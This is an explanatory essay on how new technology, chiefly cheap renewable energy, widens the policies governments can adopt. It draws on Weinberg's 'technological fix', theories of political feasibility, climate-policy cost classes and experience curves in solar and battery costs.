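# Technology as a source of political options: cheap alternatives, public policy and the role of technologists

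## The claim that technology widens political choice

According to one account of how technology affects politics, inventions matter mainly because they give governments politically feasible remedies. A government often knows about a problem and has a remedy, but would lose the next election if it adopted that remedy. A new product that does the same job more cheaply can remove that obstacle without changing anyone's opinions. The argument goes back at least to the 1960s, and people now make it most often about solar power and climate change. Some supporters also advise technologists to work on the product and keep away from party politics.

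A government in a country that runs on coal can accept the science of climate change and still keep burning coal if clean power costs more. Suppose that coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and clean power $90. A household that uses four megawatt-hours a year would pay $120 more for a clean supply. The government can add the difference to bills by requiring clean power, charge it to taxpayers through a subsidy, or tax coal until the two prices match. Under each policy, somebody pays and notices, while much of the benefit arrives decades later and in other countries. Ministers who expect to lose office over this will keep the coal plants running.

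The $30 gap in this example is the clean premium, the extra cost of the clean product over the polluting one. Clean power is a substitute, meaning a product that does the job of a harmful or contested one. Political incentives are the rewards and penalties that steer what politicians do, chiefly keeping or losing office. The feasible policy set consists of the policies a government could adopt and keep, given what is technically possible, what the policies cost and what the government's supporters will tolerate. A carbon price (a charge on greenhouse gas emissions) that one parliament passes and the next repeals was not feasible in this sense.

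Now suppose clean power falls to $50. The clean premium becomes minus $10, and the same household saves $40 a year by switching. On these figures, a rule that all new power stations must be clean would lower bills instead of raising them. The government may not need the rule, since power companies have their own reason to build the cheaper plant. Ministers still want to stay in office and care no more about the climate than before, but they can now adopt policies that would have ended their careers. Coal miners and the owners of coal plants still lose, so the example leaves out a good deal of the politics. The reasoning is common in writing on climate policy. Legal Planet's *Towards Optimal Climate Policy, Part II* (2021) argues that innovation that makes decarbonisation cheaper allows larger emission cuts for the same money, which makes them politically easier.

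### Weinberg's technological fix

The best-known statement of the general argument came from Alvin Weinberg (1915–2006), a physicist who helped design the first nuclear reactors of the Manhattan Project and became director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 1955. In *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, the historian Sean Johnston (2018) uses Weinberg's letters to trace the idea to the Watts riots of August 1965 in Los Angeles. Two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's special assistant for science and technology. He observed that riots seemed to come in the hottest part of the year and suggested that the government might air-condition the slums. In a second letter he put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. He conceded that this sounded cynical, and he wanted the air conditioners only to hold off further riots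 until deeper social changes could take effect. Harsh police treatment of a Black motorist had set off the riots, and air conditioning would not address that cause. Johnston found no written reply to either letter.

Weinberg then collected better examples, including the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's case for building safer cars instead of training better drivers. He gave two lectures the next year, and seven periodicals reprinted the second, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), within about a year. By "social engineering" he meant the laws, schooling and moral persuasion a society uses to try to change how its members behave.

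Weinberg gave two reasons for thinking social problems are harder than technical ones. The first was that social problems are hard to identify, because nobody can say when they are solved, such as when a city has been renewed or the air is clean enough. *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), the earlier of the two lectures, contrasts them with the hydrogen bomb, which either goes off or does not. His more basic reason was that solving social problems requires many more decisions. He argued that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a socially unacceptable way, so solving it means persuading many people to give up something they want now for a distant, shared gain. The atomic bomb required one decision by President Roosevelt and then a limited number by scientists and engineers. Weinberg remarked that each of them decided once whether to join the project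 and did not have to decide again with every experiment.

Weinberg's clearest example was contraception. An intrauterine device requires a woman to decide only once, whereas the pill requires her to keep up her resolve every day. He thought the device made population control in India much less hopeless, though he granted that it solved only part of the problem where men measured their manliness by the number of their children. Johnston sees the example as a transfer of power from the people with the problem to the experts who solve it.

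Weinberg defined a technological fix as an invention that would either eliminate a social problem without requiring a change in people's social attitudes, or alter the problem so that resolving it becomes more feasible. The second promise is much smaller than the first, and it is close to what a government means by a new option. Weinberg did not always distinguish the two. A decade later, in *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), he defined the fix as a way of resolving a social problem by technology with little or no change in social behaviour, which omitted the more modest version. Johnston suspects that this looseness helped the idea survive its critics.

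Two of the 1966 examples turn on price, and they come nearest to the modern argument about solar power. Southern California was short of water. A social engineer would have told people to use less of it, or to stay in the Midwest; Weinberg wanted to desalt seawater with nuclear energy. Los Angeles then paid 20 to 25 cents for a thousand gallons. To extract that much fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours of work, which at the 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour he hoped for from very large reactors comes to just under half a cent. That left some 19 cents for the stills, the pipes and the energy that any real process wastes, and Weinberg believed it would be enough. If he was right, Californians could keep their lawns and swimming pools at about the price they already paid, and no official would have to lecture them. (He expected huge plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty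 years, which was too hopeful.)

Weinberg's other example was smog. Drivers could tax themselves to pay for devices that cleaned their cars' exhaust, or somebody could offer them an electric car that was cheaper to run and did not pollute. Weinberg was describing a negative clean premium in 1966. He also had an example from the power industry, where a Florida utility had just chosen two nuclear plants because they were cheaper than conventional ones as well as cleaner.

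A government can avoid angering its citizens if it does not need to change their habits. But a measure that asks nothing of most citizens can still ruin an industry on which one region depends. Weinberg's method of counting decisions gives no special weight to a few people who will resist very hard. In his 1978 report, he noted that energy supply involves far fewer and more powerful actors than energy demand, and he took this as a reason to work on supply. A minister who has to face those actors may see their power as a reason to avoid it.

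Weinberg conceded that fixes do not get to the heart of a problem, that they are temporary and create new problems as they solve old ones, and that someone still has to take political action to put them into effect. "Technology will never replace social engineering," he concluded, and he gave the Supreme Court's decision on desegregation as an example of what society must eventually resort to. But he maintained that technology gives the social engineer broader options and more time, so that a society can change gradually where it might otherwise have changed violently. In the lecture he borrowed a phrase from Emmanuel Mesthene, who directed a Harvard programme on technology and society, to say that new technology changes the ground rules of social games, and that a hopeless game may become one that people can win.

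A technology that delays a crisis is useful only if people use the extra time to address the causes. If air conditioners had prevented riots in Los Angeles for five summers, the city could have spent those years reforming its police, or it could have taken the calm as evidence that no reform was needed. Weinberg assumed, without arguing for it, that people would use the time well.

Weinberg's grandest example also fits badly with the claim that technology broadens options. He credited the hydrogen bomb with a fragile peace between the great powers because it left men with "no rational alternative to peace", which means that it removed a choice. In the mid-1970s, Johnston reports, the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer doubted that Weinberg's method would reach the problems he most wanted to solve. They did not object to safer cars or the polio vaccine, which serve values that people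 already hold. But they thought more goods would not settle poverty, because it also involves how people stand relative to one another and what they have come to expect. If they were right, a cheap substitute helps most where people agree on the aim but balk at the cost.

Weinberg most wanted to persuade people in government. The federal government had laboratories left over from the war and the nuclear programme, and it was now concerned with poverty, cities and race. He pleaded with it to put the laboratories to work on these problems. He also had a stake in the outcome, having lobbied since the late 1940s to keep Oak Ridge supplied with work. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, compares him with the American technocrats of the 1930s, who wanted engineers to replace politicians. The technocrats liked to tell how laws and policing had failed to stop passengers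 falling from crowded streetcar platforms, until engineers built cars without platforms. Weinberg told similar stories but drew a milder lesson, that engineers should supply politicians with options and leave them to govern.

### Three claims that need separating

People who argue in this tradition often run together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Claim 1, the options claim: the main political effect of new technology is to add policies to the feasible policy set.

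Claim 2, the substitution claim: a cheap enough substitute changes policy without a direct political fight.

Claim 3, the abstention claim: technologists therefore do best to stay out of partisan politics.

Here, a technologist is anyone who develops, funds or directs the development of technology. Partisan engagement means backing a party or its candidates. It does not include arguing for a measure to all parties alike.

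The options claim can hold while the substitution claim fails, because a government may have an option and not use it. In Noahpinion's *Our climate change debates are out of date*, the economics writer Noah Smith calls cheap renewable energy by far the most important change in the climate debate in 13 years, and complains that Americans have not updated their sense of what is possible. Even if he is right about the technology, policy would not necessarily change by itself, and his complaint is partly that the debate has not changed. Mesthene made a more general point in a passage that students discussed in Grinnell College's *Evolution of Technology* (2014), writing that much technology "lies fallow" because society fails to respond to the opportunities it creates.

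News that clean energy has become cheaper can even slow a government down. In *Renewables Have Won*, the energy economist Mark Jaccard recounts a conversation with someone who wanted to tell a cabinet that renewables were now cheaper than fossil fuels. Jaccard warned that the cabinet would use this as a reason to put off the stringent but politically difficult pricing or regulation that he thought a rapid change still required. This is one adviser's prediction about how ministers behave, and it has not been measured, but the mechanism is plausible. In the coal example above, a plant that is already paid for may cost less to run than a new clean plant costs to build and operate. Closing the old plant early still takes a decision that somebody will fight, and a minister who can say that the market is already solving the problem has an excuse not to make it.

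The substitution claim can hold even when the abstention claim fails, because it concerns what happens once a substitute is cheap, not how it became cheap. Politics played a large part in making solar power cheap. Brookings (2018) credits advocacy coalitions, which persuaded governments to support solar power, with making the industry's very rapid growth possible, and MacroPolo likewise points to decades of government incentives and state-driven research. So when a cheap product spares a government a political fight, others may already have had that fight over a subsidy years earlier.

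That history alone does not refute the abstention claim, since a coalition can lobby every party and endorse none. But the claim fails if the parties differ on whether to support the technology. If one party would fund research into clean power for ten years and its rival would cancel the programme, an engineer who wants power to reach $50 has a reason to care who wins, even if nobody will need to fight about power stations once it does. However, if an industry openly backs one party, the other may come to see its product as an enemy's and cut the support when it wins office. Whether it is riskier to stay out or to take sides depends on the country and the technology, and the "therefore" in the abstention claim leaves this out.

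Technologists also have reasons to stay out of politics that have nothing to do with cheap substitutes. A speaker quoted in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, thought engineers and scientists were nearly the worst people to have in politics, because they look for problems to solve where there are only other people. If that is true, perhaps technologists should stay out even where cheap products change nothing.

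Weinberg avoided party politics but lobbied governments. He pressed the Johnson administration to air-condition public housing. Johnston records that in 1968 Weinberg declined an invitation to join a campaign group for Richard Nixon, explaining that he tried to keep his political beliefs apart from his public statements. He then sent every major presidential candidate a paper asking for federal money for nuclear complexes that would desalt seawater and make fertiliser. Despite staying out of the campaign, he was caught up in politics in 1973, when he lost the directorship of Oak Ridge under Nixon because he had publicly criticised reactor safety.

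## How a new technology makes a policy possible for a government

The options claim rests on a short argument about what politicians can afford to do:

1. A government adopts, and keeps, only the policies that the supporters it needs will tolerate.
2. Whether they tolerate a policy depends on what it costs and on who bears the cost.
3. New technology can lower the cost of dealing with a problem.
4. So new technology can enlarge the feasible policy set.

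The argument works only if premises 2 and 3 refer to the same cost. A new product has to lower the cost to the people whose support the government needs, so cheaper power does little for a minister whose supporters are coal miners.

### Whose tolerance counts

Under Premise 1, politicians want to keep their jobs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two other American political scientists built a general theory of government on the same assumption. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) begins with two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In the theory, leaders with a large winning coalition put more weight on effective public policy, while leaders with a small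 one concentrate on private rewards for their few supporters.

Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. With 100 essential supporters, the leader can give each of them $10 million. With ten million, each would get only $100, so the leader does better to buy something everyone can use, such as clean air or a reliable grid. A cheap clean technology therefore gives more new options to a leader who depends on millions of people with power bills than to one who depends on a few families that own the mines. Clean power reduces those families' income, and better solar panels would reduce it further.

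Under the theory, democratic leaders also have a reason to be careful. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, points to a conclusion in the group's book *The Logic of Political Survival* that good policies often hurt a leader's chances of staying in power and bad ones often help. In a democracy, the winning coalition is a large share of the selectorate, so a supporter who deserts the leader has a fair chance of joining the challenger's coalition. Supporters therefore have little reason to put up with an expensive policy.

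Premise 1 does not always hold. Governments sometimes impose a cost soon after an election and hope that voters will have forgotten it by the next one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) also point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that some policymakers thrive on challenging vested interests. But the argument needs only a tendency, since a lower cost makes a policy easier to adopt for a brave government as well as a timid one.

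*Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, calls a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if it is one "we could actually bring about." Whether something is feasible can therefore depend on who "we" are. In the coal-burning country described earlier, the households could always have paid an extra $120 a year each for clean power if they had all been willing, but their government could not have made them pay and stayed in office. Clean power was feasible for the society but not for its government, and the cheaper plant makes it feasible for the government too. Perhaps voters ought to pay anyway, but telling a minister so does not give the government a way to adopt clean power and stay in office.

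Feasibility also comes in degrees. A government cannot change the laws of physics, but budgets, institutions and habits only make some policies harder than others. A common refinement therefore treats feasibility as the probability that people would succeed if they tried. On this view, the "feasible policy set" usually has no sharp boundary. A fall in a technology's price may make many policies more likely to succeed without guaranteeing that any of them will.

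### What supporters will pay

American energy politics provides decent evidence for premise 2. Energy analyst Devin Hartman's *Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37% of voters valued cost most about energy, 36% the availability of power, and 19% the effect on the climate. Even Democrats ranked cost and availability slightly ahead of climate. The paper also cites a finding that 61% of voters in battleground areas called climate change at least a very serious problem but considered it far less important than affordability.

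People may also tolerate a costly policy for a while if few of them notice what they are paying. On the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange in August 2026, the journalist Matthew Yglesias compared the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 American law that subsidised clean energy, with measures that raise the price of dirty energy. He argued that the subsidies provoked no massive backlash, whereas higher fuel prices brought the yellow-vest protesters onto the streets in France. The American subsidies were expensive too, but taxpayers paid for them through the federal budget and did not see the cost each time they filled a tank.

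Suppose the most that households would pay for a clean-energy policy is spread evenly between $0 and $40 a month, and each household supports the policy if it costs no more than that household's limit. If the policy costs each household *c* dollars a month, the share in favour is (40 − *c*)/40. Support is 25% at $30 and 75% at $10, and the policy wins a majority once the cost falls below $20.

Suppose that incumbents, the firms, workers and regions that earn their living from the existing technology, organise and remove 20 points of support through advertising and warnings about lost jobs. The policy then has to start with more than 70% support to finish with more than half, so its monthly cost must fall below $12. At $15, most households would have accepted the policy without this campaign, but the government cannot pass it. Each dollar off the monthly cost adds 2.5 points of support, so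 engineers have to cut the cost by another $8 a month to offset the campaign.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that what households will pay is spread evenly. If instead 60% of households will pay nothing and the other 40% are spread evenly between $0 and $40, support is 10% at $30, 30% at $10 and still only 39% at $1. Once the policy is free, the 60% have no reason to object on grounds of cost, and support jumps to 100% before any opposition from the incumbents. In such a country, years of progress in the laboratory would make almost no political difference until the clean premium reached zero. People who stress the day when clean power becomes cheaper than coal implicitly have this kind of country in mind. The surveys above rank people's priorities but do not measure how much they would pay, so they cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

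The distribution of the cost matters as well as its size. With the even spread described earlier, the government could instead charge a quarter of households, chosen without regard to their views, $40 a month and the rest nothing. The average cost would still be $10 and support would still be 75%. But each opponent would pay $480 a year instead of $120, and so would have a much stronger reason to join a campaign against the policy.

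In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of who organises to influence policy. Anyone who would gain from a policy can leave the campaigning to others and still benefit. When the gain is small and the group is large, nearly everyone does. But a few firms with a lot to lose can see that their own efforts make a difference. If a million households would each save $40 a year and one coal company would lose $30 million, the households have more at stake in total, but only the company will hire lobbyists.

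Hartman finds this pattern in American electricity, where policies that cost the public little can still be expensive for influential companies. Reforms that would let new suppliers compete would lower both bills and emissions, but established utilities lobby hard against them and consumers rarely organise to support them. In the Northeast, he reports, owners of existing energy assets even funded environmental groups to oppose power lines that would have imported emissions-free hydropower.

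### When a cheaper product is still a costly choice

The price of a product is only part of the burden on the person who has to use it, which complicates Premise 3, although that premise looks like the safest of the three because engineers have made many things cheaper. The economists Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) met this difficulty when comparing two ways of estimating the cost of cutting greenhouse gases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, works from the bottom up, estimating the lifetime expense of 43 activities, such as installing wind turbines or driving electric cars, against the technology that each would replace. Three well-known economic models work from the top down and represent emission cuts as taking resources from other investment.

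The panel estimates that the world could cut its emissions in 2030 by 16% while saving money. All three economic models give a figure of zero, because their builders assume that people would already have taken any such savings. At costs up to $50 a tonne, the panel finds possible cuts of 43%, while the three models average 26%. Almost all of the disagreement is over whether free emission cuts exist. When Kotchen and his co-authors left out the cuts that supposedly cost nothing, the results of the two methods were within two percentage points of each other at costs between $20 and $50 a tonne.

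An electric car may cost less than its petrol rival over its lifetime, but a buyer may still prefer the petrol car because it is familiar, because its purchase price is lower or because there is nowhere nearby to charge an electric one. The panel's bottom-up figures leave out these obstacles. But people and firms do waste money, so a top-down model that assumes there are no free savings must overstate the cost. Kotchen and colleagues suspect that the bottom-up estimates are too low and the top-down ones too high.

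A technology's hidden drawbacks matter to a government as much as its price. In the invented country with the even spread, a substitute that saves a household $5 a month but is $15 a month worse in the household's own estimation leaves it $10 a month worse off, and a rule requiring the substitute gets 75% support instead of everyone's. Yglesias gave a harsher example on Columbia Energy Exchange. Most homes in Maine burn oil, which is expensive and dirty, but if the whole state relied on electric heat pumps, a power failure in winter could kill many people. He thought 95% reliability was far from good enough. A technologist who works only on the price of the heat pump may not reduce the risk that worries people.

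### A solution ready before the crisis

Besides being affordable, a remedy has to be available at the right moment. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reached the agenda of the American federal government, proposed that three separate processes have to come together. People must be paying attention to a problem, a workable solution must exist, and politicians must have a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called these processes "streams" and the brief periods when they meet "windows of opportunity".

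A workable solution has to come first because attention can shift to a problem overnight and move on within weeks, whereas a serious proposal takes years to develop. In their account of Kingdon, Cairney and Zahariadis write that experts therefore work out solutions in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. Most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. They add that attention to a problem may grow and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, an invention can make a government more willing to discuss a problem, as well as better able to deal with it.

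Kingdon listed the tests that a proposal has to pass while experts and officials argue over it:

- It must be technically feasible.
- It must fit the values of the specialists in the field.
- Its expected costs must be tolerable.
- The public, or an important part of it, must find it acceptable.
- Elected politicians must be reasonably likely to listen.

A new technology directly affects the first and third tests and can help with the last two by lowering the cost. It does much less for the second. An energy specialist who objects to nuclear power on principle will not support it just because a reactor has become cheaper. The same policy may also pass the technical test more easily in one industry than in another. In Zahariadis's study of privatisation in Britain, technical feasibility was less of an issue for telephones than for railways.

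Kingdon's scheme had no separate stream for technology, but some later scholars have added one. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes it as the work of developers, manufacturers, users and others who promote an innovation through research, the creation of markets and the transfer of know-how. Their activity tends to stay within that stream, so an invention can do well among its promoters without anyone turning it into a proposal for a minister. According to *Conceptualizing energy democracy using the multiple streams framework*, energy transitions also require people to frame the problem, design the policy and campaign for it, and a different group is mainly responsible for each task. Even when solar panels are cheap, for example, someone still has to write the rule on how a household with panels may sell power to the grid.

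Kingdon's framework is better as a guide to what to look for than as a tested theory. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) identifies 334 articles applying it between 2014 and 2022, but repeats an earlier review's complaint that scholars use its terms without agreeing on their definitions. Researchers can easily find a problem, a solution and a willing politician when they look back at any successful law, so they would need to measure all three beforehand to show that the lack of a solution had held a government back.

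### Four classes of climate policy

In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Hartman sorts American climate policies by what it costs to prevent one tonne of emissions. He expects the cheaper ones to pass more easily and last longer. His dividing lines come from the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, which can count harm worldwide (global) or only within the United States (domestic). The Obama administration used a global value of $42, the first Trump administration a mostly domestic one of $1 to $8, and the Biden administration $190. Hartman suggests that the Obama and Trump values best match what American politicians will accept, so his lines fall at about $8 and $42.

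| Class | Cost of preventing a tonne | Hartman's examples | Prospects, in his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Below zero | Faster permits for energy projects; competition in electricity; efficient research funding | Broadest support across parties, though incumbents often resist |
| II | From zero to the domestic benefit | Basic reporting of emissions | Often acceptable, because the country gains on balance |
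| III | Between the domestic and the global benefit | A strict limit on emissions with tradable permits | Uneven support; often needs other countries to do the same |
| IV | Above the global benefit | Bans on gas in buildings; subsidies for mature technologies | Hard to pass and hardest to keep |

The coal example shows how technology moves a policy up the table. Suppose each megawatt-hour of coal power emits one tonne of carbon dioxide. If clean power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour than coal power, a rule that replaces coal with clean power costs $30 for each tonne it prevents, which puts it in Class III. If the difference falls to $5, the rule moves to Class II, and if clean power becomes $10 cheaper than coal power, it moves to Class I. The rule and the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide are the same in all three cases.

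Hartman's main evidence that expensive policies do not last is the Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats passed in 2022 without Republican votes. A modelling exercise in 2023 put its average cost at $83 a tonne, and by 2025 one estimate of the cost to taxpayers had reached $600. That year Republicans passed a law that phased out the subsidies for wind, solar and electric cars but generally kept those for younger industries. This fits his prediction, but the two parties disagreed about much more than the cost per tonne. The surviving subsidies are not obviously cheap either. Support for a young technology may prevent little pollution per dollar at first, and Hartman puts it in Classes II and III because he counts the savings he expects as the industry learns.

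The class a policy falls into also depends on the estimated global benefit of cutting a tonne of emissions, which administrations keep changing. If the 2022 subsidies cost $83 a tonne, they belong in Class IV when the benefit is $42 and in Class III when it is $190. If they cost $600 a tonne, they belong in Class IV either way. R Street, the think tank that lists Hartman's paper on its *Climate* page, describes its aim there as moving away from heavy-handed regulation and towards private markets. His top class consists largely of measures that such a group would favour in any case.

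State rules that require utilities to buy renewable power fit the pattern less well. In the Mid-Atlantic states in 2025, they cost between $11 and $66 per tonne of emissions prevented, and the portions reserved for solar power cost between $70 and $831. Still, by late 2024, 15 states and the District of Columbia had set targets of at least half of all electricity sold. The rules add an average of 4% to bills in the states that have them, and few customers could find the charge. A limit on emissions with tradable permits usually costs less per tonne, but it covers far more of the economy, everyone can see the price, and it has had a harder time politically. Hartman acknowledges that politicians respond to the total cost and how visible it is, and that his classes measure neither.

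Class I reforms, the cheapest, have the widest appeal but still stall, partly because of the lobbying that Olson would have predicted. Hartman also blames a shortage of expertise, which cheaper turbines do not fix. In Hartman's account, the rules for power markets are highly technical, and federal and state regulators lack the staff to carry out their existing policies properly, let alone write new ones.

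### New options, lower prices and shifts of power

An invention can give governments an option they never had. Before scientists developed a polio vaccine, no health minister could have immunised children against polio on any budget. More often, technology makes an existing option cheaper. Governments could have required low-carbon electricity decades ago, for example from dams and nuclear plants, and the difference now is mainly that it costs less. It is harder to show that a lower price changed policy than to show that nobody could do something before, because the policy might already have been affordable but blocked for some other reason.

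A lower price can also make a policy easy and unnecessary at about the same time. From 2016, a handful of American states banned coal. Hartman concludes that the bans cost little and prevented few emissions, since companies had little interest in expanding coal even where the law allowed it. Cheap natural gas was the main reason. The bans were clearly within the feasible policy set, but their small effect makes it doubtful that they count as victories for technology over politics.

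Options created in one country can spread to others. On Columbia Energy Exchange, Yglesias urged climate campaigners to think about what would influence decisions in India, Nigeria and Indonesia, because climate change is a global problem. His host, Jason Bordoff, noted that 88 or 89% of emissions come from outside the United States. An American subsidy for one more wind turbine in Maine has little effect abroad. If Americans invent something that people elsewhere want, other governments gain an option without having to win the political argument over funding its invention.

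Technology can also affect policy by changing who holds power. In the invented example, suppose a new industry grows large enough to lobby for itself and cuts the incumbents' effect from 20 points to 10. The policy can now pass at any cost below $16 instead of $12, although the product is no cheaper than before. But a shift in power can also limit a government's options. Signé reports research by Khanal and colleagues on how large technology companies draw attention to some problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. A government that comes to depend on such a company may gain new services but find it harder to regulate their supplier. The claim that technology gives governments more options therefore needs evidence about the options they lose as well as those they gain, and the new options may themselves do harm.

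### Feasible policies that governments do not choose

Even if all three premises hold, they show only what a government could do. A minister compares a policy with the alternatives, including leaving things as they are. In the invented country, a policy costing $10 keeps 55% support after the incumbents have campaigned, so the government would survive it. But if 65% are content with a government that does nothing, a minister who cares only about the next election will do nothing. To show that a government will choose the policy, the argument needs a further premise, that the new option serves the politician better than the alternatives.

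Reaching the agenda does not guarantee adoption either. Signé describes a two-stage model from Herweg and colleagues, in which a problem and a solution first combine to produce a proposal, and politicians then have to gather the votes for it. At the second stage, an actor with a veto can stop a proposal that most people would accept. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Up in 2029* (2026) also treats a feasible policy as one of several conditions, which include politics that is ready to break with the status quo. Climate change meets such conditions poorly, because its effects take longer than a presidential term to build up and are much worse in some places than in others.

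Some critics go further and give technology a minor role. *When It Comes to Climate Solutions, Technical Fixes Aren’t Enough*, published in The Nation, argues that technical tipping points hardly matter without political will. It cites California, the first American state to ban the sale of new petrol cars from 2035, a step that might once have been unthinkable.

Political will was not enough in California until the technology improved. The state first ordered carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles in 1990, when the batteries were poor and expensive, and had to retreat. Hartman calls that programme a failure, unlike the state's successful rules for cleaner petrol cars, and says that regulators' results often depend on how accurately they have judged the cost of the technology. By the time California adopted the 2035 ban, carmakers were selling electric cars in large numbers. Technology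 had made the ban possible to adopt, but the state also needed a federal waiver to enforce it, which Congress voted to revoke in 2025.

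## What "cheap renewable energy" means and how it came about

Solar panels, wind turbines and electric car batteries became far cheaper over decades in which governments paid for research and guaranteed manufacturers a market. People who call renewable energy cheap may mean that a new solar farm produces electricity cheaply, that a whole country can run cheaply on such farms, or that a company can make a profit by building one. Writers often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of the others.

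### The experience curve

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about the same proportion each time the total number ever built doubled. The experience curve is this observed fall in a product's unit cost as the total quantity ever made grows. In Wright's version,

cost = a·x^(−b)

where *x* is the total quantity ever made, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how steeply the cost falls. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large *x* already was. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling:

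learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

*Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on how to divide investment among technologies, uses the same definition and adds random shocks, since real costs fluctuate around the line. If *b* is about 0.32, the learning rate is 20%.

At that rate, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level, so a $100 panel would cost about $11. By then the industry has made 1,024 times as many panels. Early doublings are much easier to reach than later ones, because an industry that has made 1,000 panels needs only another 1,000 to cut its cost by a fifth, while one that has made a million needs another million.

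Somebody also has to buy the early panels while they still cost more than the alternatives. Suppose an industry has made 1,000 panels, the next one costs $100, and a rival product does the same job for $50. At a 20% learning rate, the panels match the rival's price once the industry has made about 8,600 in total. Until then, buyers together pay about $107,000 more than they would have paid for the rival. At a 10% learning rate, it takes about 96,000 panels and the extra cost is roughly $790,000. Later buyers get the cheaper panels without paying any of that extra cost.

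### Costs in 2025

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used cost figures. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) contains its estimates for plants completed in 2025. For power plants, the report gives the levelised cost, which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it produces over its life.

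| Technology | Average cost in 2025 | Fall since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | $44 per megawatt-hour | 89% |
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | 71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | 63% |
| Four-hour grid batteries | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, installed | about 95% |

More than 90% of the large renewable projects completed that year produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. China has a large effect on the averages because it built almost two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity and three-quarters of its new wind capacity. Without China, the average rises to $55 for solar and $51 for onshore wind.

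Dardour and colleagues estimate that the cost of building a plant has a learning rate of 34% for solar and 25% for onshore wind. The solar rate is well above the usual estimate of about 20%, partly because it includes some unusual years. Between 2022 and 2024, the price of solar modules fell by about two-thirds, mainly because Chinese companies had built so many factories that they were selling at close to the cost of production. That left them little profit margin to cut further. China has since begun to consolidate the industry, and in April 2026 it ended a tax rebate on exports of some solar products. IRENA expects some upward pressure on building costs in 2026 and then a slower decline, with solar falling from $667 per kilowatt in 2025 to $351 in 2035.

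Battery price figures vary with how much of the system they include. The price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, who heads clean transport research at the energy analysts BloombergNEF. At a learning rate of 20%, close to many published estimates for lithium-ion cells, that fall takes almost twelve doublings. Packs for grid storage cost only $70 on average, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025), while IRENA's $140 also covers the rest of the installation. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest drop to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and a cheaper chemistry, although battery metals grew more expensive that year.

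### Why the curve does not show what caused the fall

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets out the usual explanation of the curve. The total quantity made is a measure of experience, experienced companies find improvements, and the improvements lower costs. If this is right, a government that pays people to buy solar panels this year makes panels cheaper next year. But the curve could have other causes.

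Costs might simply fall with time. If the total quantity made doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year. The theory that costs fall by 10.6% a year regardless of how much anyone buys would fit the data equally well. When output grows at a steady rate, no statistical test can tell the two theories apart, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out. They have opposite implications for policy, since a government that believed costs fall with time alone would save its money and wait.

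Research is another possible cause. Laboratories often make progress in the same years that factories expand, and a formula with only one variable attributes all of the savings to the factories. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that such a formula therefore overstates what companies learn by producing. Causation also runs in the other direction, because people buy more panels when panels are cheap. IRENA includes this effect in its own model, in which a 1% fall in the cost of solar goes with about 1.3% more installation each year.

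IRENA's regional estimates show how misleading a learning rate can be. The estimated rate for solar is 49% in Europe, 29% in the United States and 22% in China, which makes nearly all the panels. Europe's rate is probably highest because its installed total doubled fewer times while the panels it imported got cheaper, so savings made in Chinese factories are counted as the result of each European doubling.

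So the case that buyers helped to make solar power cheap has to rest on history.

### Who paid for cheap solar power

In Hear This Idea's *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, Nemet, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, summarises his book on how solar power became cheap. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, wanted power for equipment in remote places, and the first commercial solar cell followed in 1958. Customers with no power line will pay a great deal for a little electricity. Such buyers, and later Japanese toy makers, kept the industry going when governments had lost interest.

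After the oil crisis of 1973, the American government spent a couple of billion dollars on solar research over about ten years. The money attracted engineers from the space programme and the electronics industry, and by some accounts they had worked out most of the design of today's solar panel by the end of that period. In 1981, the year Ronald Reagan took office, the government cut the solar research budget by 90%. The next big push came from Japan in the mid-1990s, when the government offered households a rebate covering part of the price of solar panels, and hundreds of thousands of households bought them.

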